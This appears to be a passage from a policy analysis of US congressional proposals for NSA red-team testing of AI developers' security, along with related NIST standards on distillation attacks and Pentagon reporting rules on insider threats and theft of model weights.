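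Security testers can face criminal charges if they get permission from the wrong party. In 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired the security firm Coalfire to test its buildings, and sheriff's deputies arrested two of the firm's employees inside a county courthouse at night. The state had approved the test, but the county owned the building and said nobody had asked it. Prosecutors dropped the charges several months later. NSA staff might have better legal protection, but a dispute between the agency and a data center's landlord would still embarrass everyone involved.

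The developer's customers are a larger group. Executive Order 12333 lets intelligence agencies collect information about Americans "with the consent of the person concerned", and a customer who asked a chatbot about her divorce has not consented to the NSA's testing. The testers could avoid any server that holds conversations, which would protect customers but make the exercise less realistic. The better rule is to let them pass through such a server but forbid them to copy or keep what is on it, and to have someone outside the NSA check the logs afterwards.

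Finally, somebody has to decide what to do about the flaws the testers find. If they get in through a former contractor's account, the developer can close the account and nobody else needs to know. But if they get in through an unknown flaw in storage software that thousands of companies use, including some in China, the developer will want the software's maker to fix it, while part of the NSA would rather keep it for spying.

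The government weighs such cases through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which the developer has no part. Section 710 of S. 4615 would give the NSA 90 days to report whether the process can handle flaws in AI systems, including those that allow "model theft or extraction attacks". The report would also cover whether the agency would send vendors too many notices. In a separate briefing, the NSA would tell the intelligence committees whether outsiders' growing ability to find flaws with AI changes the case for disclosing them. It probably does, because a secret flaw is worth less to the NSA if a foreign service's model is likely to find it soon.

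None of this would require the agency to tell a developer, or the maker of the software, what it found. The developer should insist on that disclosure before giving anyone access, and a statute could make it a condition of every test.

### What became law and what fell out

Congress has twice enacted provisions on the center, each time in an intelligence act inside the NDAA. Both times, the main new duty was to write guidance. Guidance costs little to produce, requires nothing of companies, and leaves the director free to decide what it contains.

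The negotiators removed nearly everything that would have cost money or limited the director's discretion. In 2024 they dropped the test-bed and the procedures for briefing vendors on foreign threats. In 2025 they dropped the test-bed again, along with the playbook's visits, reports to Congress and study of a government-run project. The only firm deadline they kept was for establishing the center, which already existed.

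Congress did support other AI testing. The law that left out the NSA's test-bed in 2025 ordered the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models and a task force to build "AI sandboxes", isolated computing environments for experiments, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those provisions serve the military's own use of AI, whereas the test-bed would have spent the NSA's money on outside researchers and companies' models. The test-bed also had no obvious supporter outside the Senate committee.

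The way these laws pass also favors modest provisions. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* reported that congressional leaders released the final fiscal 2026 NDAA on a Sunday evening for consideration that week. The article's account of the bill's cyber, intelligence and AI measures did not mention Section 6601. A duty to write guidance can pass this way without anyone objecting, but a power to break into American companies probably could not, and should not.

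This pattern comes from only two laws, and the negotiators explained almost nothing, so it is only a rough guide to the fiscal 2027 bills. It suggests that the House's promise to "codify and expand" the center is the most likely to survive in some form, because it could require very little. The Senate's threat-sharing pilot has better odds than the test-bed because it costs less and does not oblige the NSA to share anything, and because the House committee also wants more sharing on AI threats. However, in 2024 Congress dropped the briefings even though they were optional too.

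The NDAA itself has also lost Democratic support as it has moved through the House. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version 44 to 12 on June 4, with support from several Democrats, including Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. When the full House voted in July, only six Democrats supported the bill.

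None of these bills proposed tests of developers' defenses, such as a staged theft of model weights. An opponent of the test-bed can argue that Congress considered it and rejected it, but nobody can make that argument about defense tests. A lawyer looking for authority for them in existing law therefore has no rejected proposal to explain.

It is less clear why nobody proposed one. Sponsors may have assumed, correctly, that developers can hire private testers. Private testers lack the NSA's knowledge of how particular states operate, but Section 701 could supply some of that without sending NSA staff into anyone's network. For most developers, good private testers with access to the right intelligence would be nearly as useful as the NSA's own testers, and far less troubling. The case for using the NSA itself is strongest for the few companies whose models a foreign government would spend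 years trying to steal.

### Proposals that use other agencies

Other members of Congress have tried to protect developers without the NSA. Representatives Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act on October 22, 2026. MeriTalk reported that the bill would have NIST, the civilian standards agency, work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. NIST would also set up a roundtable of AI companies and infrastructure operators to write standards for using AI in cyber defense. The bill went to the House Science Committee.

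NIST has a clear advantage with companies that would rather not deal with an intelligence agency. It publishes its standards, it has no use for the companies' secrets, and many security teams already follow its advice. But it doesn't intercept communications, so it would learn about a new distillation campaign only when a developer or another agency told it. The bill also repeats the main weakness of Section 6601, because it sets no deadline for establishing the standards on distillation. NIST would have 180 days to start talking to companies and, once it had established the standards, a year to publish them.

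The Pentagon has a stronger tool because it can refuse to buy a company's AI. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, already law, requires the defense secretary to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI the department uses. The Congressional Research Service describes these as procurement requirements, so they should apply to the companies that sell the AI as well as the officials who run it. The Pentagon could also require an independent firm to test security defenses, though neither the Congressional Research Service nor Nextgov mentions such a plan.

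S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, would add reporting duties for the largest suppliers. Senators Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Kirsten Gillibrand (D-New York) introduced it on September 29, 2026, and it went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), it would cover companies that have or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total and that either spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years or use a model from a company that did.

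These suppliers would report how they vet staff, control access and prevent the theft of model weights, and recertify the information at least every 90 days. They would also report espionage, theft and sabotage. If something posed an acute risk to national security, they would have to notify the department within 72 hours of learning of it, and the defense secretary would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees. The 72-hour deadline would probably apply if a departing engineer copied a supplier's newest weights. The NSA bills would not require suppliers to report such a theft.

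The bill applies only to companies that seek Pentagon funding. Under its second test, a contractor that builds its product on another company's model would have to report on the security of a model it doesn't control. The contractor might know very little about how the developer screens its engineers, and a developer with no large defense contracts of its own would have no duty under the bill to tell it.

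S. 5601 would also give the Pentagon only the company's own account of its security. The reporting rules that The Vanguard USA describes would not provide for checking that account by trying to break in.
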